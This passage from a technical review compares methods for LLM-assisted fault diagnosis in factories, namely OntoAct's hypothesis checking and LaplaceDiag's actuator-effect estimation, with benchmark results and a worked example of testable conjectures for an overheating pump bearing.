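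*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) requires a hypothesis to state what should be observable if it is true. A language model first draws general rules, such as "a machine stops when its supplier fails", from old maintenance records. During a new fault, the model proposes hypotheses, and a program checks them against current readings.

A hypothesis must name the relationships it relies on and at least one expected condition, such as "the configured output of machine B differs from the plan". The program first decides whether to admit the hypothesis by checking that its parts and relationships make sense and that it keeps every condition of any rule it uses. It then gives an admitted hypothesis $h$, with expected conditions $\Phi(h)$, one of three ratings:

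$$\text{Status}(h) = \begin{cases} \text{refuted} & \text{if a reading contradicts any condition in } \Phi(h) \\ \text{confirmed} & \text{if readings satisfy every condition in } \Phi(h) \\ \text{open} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A missing reading leaves a condition unknown, so it cannot refute the hypothesis. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for software that changes engineering designs, where a missing fact leaves a decision unresolved and only a confirmed violation makes it negative.

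Passing the test is weaker evidence than the word "confirmed" suggests, because rival hypotheses can pass on the same readings. If the only condition for "the bearing lacks grease" is a rise in bearing temperature, the pump's record confirms it, but the same record also confirms "the load is heavier". A useful list of conditions must include a reading that would differ between the rival hypotheses. If the grease hypothesis also required normal motor current, it would stay open until somebody measured the current. OntoAct can also withdraw a confirmation if a later reading or a failed repair contradicts it.

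The researchers tested OntoAct in simulated factories, each with one hidden fault. The next table gives results for the largest factories, where all systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, with reasoning turned off. "Chain" tasks require tracing a stoppage through several machines, "combination" tasks linking an old repair to a current plan, and "elimination" tasks ruling out familiar faults. IfR writes its rules in ordinary language, and NeSyC checks actions against learned logical rules.

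| System | Chain | Combination | Elimination | All repaired | Failed repairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5.9% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 16.1 |
| IfR | 23.5% | 90.9% | 100.0% | 65.0% | 17.8 |
| NeSyC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| OntoAct | 82.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 1.6 |

OntoAct's biggest advantage was in tracing chains. On elimination, the task most like choosing between a dry bearing and a heavier load, it did no better than IfR, with a difference of one task out of 12. But a failed repair did not end a task, so a system could succeed by replacing one part after another. OntoAct needed far fewer attempts overall, which matters more in a real factory, where each attempt uses parts and production time.

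A stronger model or more reasoning improved the results further. In medium-sized factories, OntoAct repaired 83.3% of the 36 faults with Luna, 97.2% when Luna was allowed to reason, and 100% with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. Its failed repairs fell from 2.4 per task to 0.75 with reasoning and 0.44 with Terra. Other systems also improved, but those tested with Terra or added reasoning still made 7.9 to 13.7 failed repairs per task.

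These comparisons are between complete systems, so they do not separate the effect of checking hypotheses from the effect of the rules OntoAct drew from old records. Every task also contained a real fault, so the results do not show how often OntoAct would wrongly confirm a fault after a false alarm.

### Naming a component without naming a cause

A detector can also narrow the search without claiming to know the cause. Niggemann (2026), in *LaplaceDiag*, learns from healthy recordings how each actuator, such as a pump or valve, affects the sensors. The method predicts the sensor readings $\hat{Y}$ from earlier measurements $h$ and the actuator commands $U$:

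$$\hat{Y} = b(h) + GU$$

The function $b$ predicts how past operation will continue, and the matrix $G$ describes what each command adds. During operation, the method keeps $b$ fixed, re-estimates $G$ from recent data and compares it with a healthy reference. If the same command to a pump raises the water level less than it used to, that pump becomes a candidate cause.

The answer may be one candidate, several candidates, "no detected change" or "not determined". "Not determined" applies when the data contain too little information, for example when two pumps always received the same commands, so their effects cannot be separated. "No detected change" does not mean the plant is healthy.

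In simulations of two pumps, one pump at a time lost 40% or 60% of its effectiveness. LaplaceDiag named only the faulty pump in 113 of 120 recordings. A method based on a more accurate forecasting network did so in 57 and left the other 63 ambiguous, so more accurate forecasts did not improve diagnosis. The pump commands varied independently, which made it much easier to establish the direction of influence than in a plant where a controller adjusts the pumps in response to the sensors. No final result was "not determined", so the test does not show whether the method gives that answer when it should.

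A second test ran on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. When feed pressure fell, the plant's controller compensated by changing the command to a valve. LaplaceDiag named that valve in 248 of 249 evaluations, which counted as correct. The valve showed which feed line was affected but had not caused the problem, so a language model that reported the result as "the valve failed" would have been wrong almost every time.

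Niggemann therefore calls the candidates hypotheses for inspection. Even when the method correctly identifies a pump, physical evidence is needed to tell whether the pump is damaged or resistance in the pipes has increased. An evidence record could give the result as "Candidate: pump 1; cause not determined", so that the language model isn't given a cause to repeat as a finding.

### Keeping conjectures, with their tests

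Strict evidence rules may throw away useful ideas. An experienced mechanic may suspect dry grease before any reading supports it, and a system that reports only proven causes would report nothing until it was too late. For example, NeSyC made no failed repairs in the factory tests because it carried out no repairs at all. *OntoAct* attributes NeSyC's low scores in a separate survival game to learned conditions so restrictive that the system kept waiting instead of acting.

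But the rules can allow conjectures and restrict what a system does with them. OntoAct requires a confirmed hypothesis for repairs that need an explanation, but not for inspections. In the medium-sized factories, it proposed an average of 3.4 possible faults per task and included the true one in 32 of 36 tasks. IfR proposed nine and included the true one in 24. Checking proposals therefore did not stop OntoAct from considering the right fault in most tasks, though its better rules may also have helped.

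Each conjecture should come with a test that could rule it out, as in the pump's evidence-bound prompt. The number of conjectures should not be fixed, because requiring exactly three encouraged the cloud models to pad their answers. For the pump, the list might look like this.

| Conjecture | Reason to consider it | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bearing lacks grease | Greasing is three weeks overdue | Open the housing | Enough clean grease |
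| The load is heavier | It would also heat the bearing | Measure the motor current | Normal current |
| The probe reads too high | Only one probe measures this bearing | Use a second thermometer | Both show the same temperature |

The checks with the second thermometer and the current meter should come first, because both are quick and can be done while the pump is running. If the second thermometer reads 61 °C, nobody has to open the housing.
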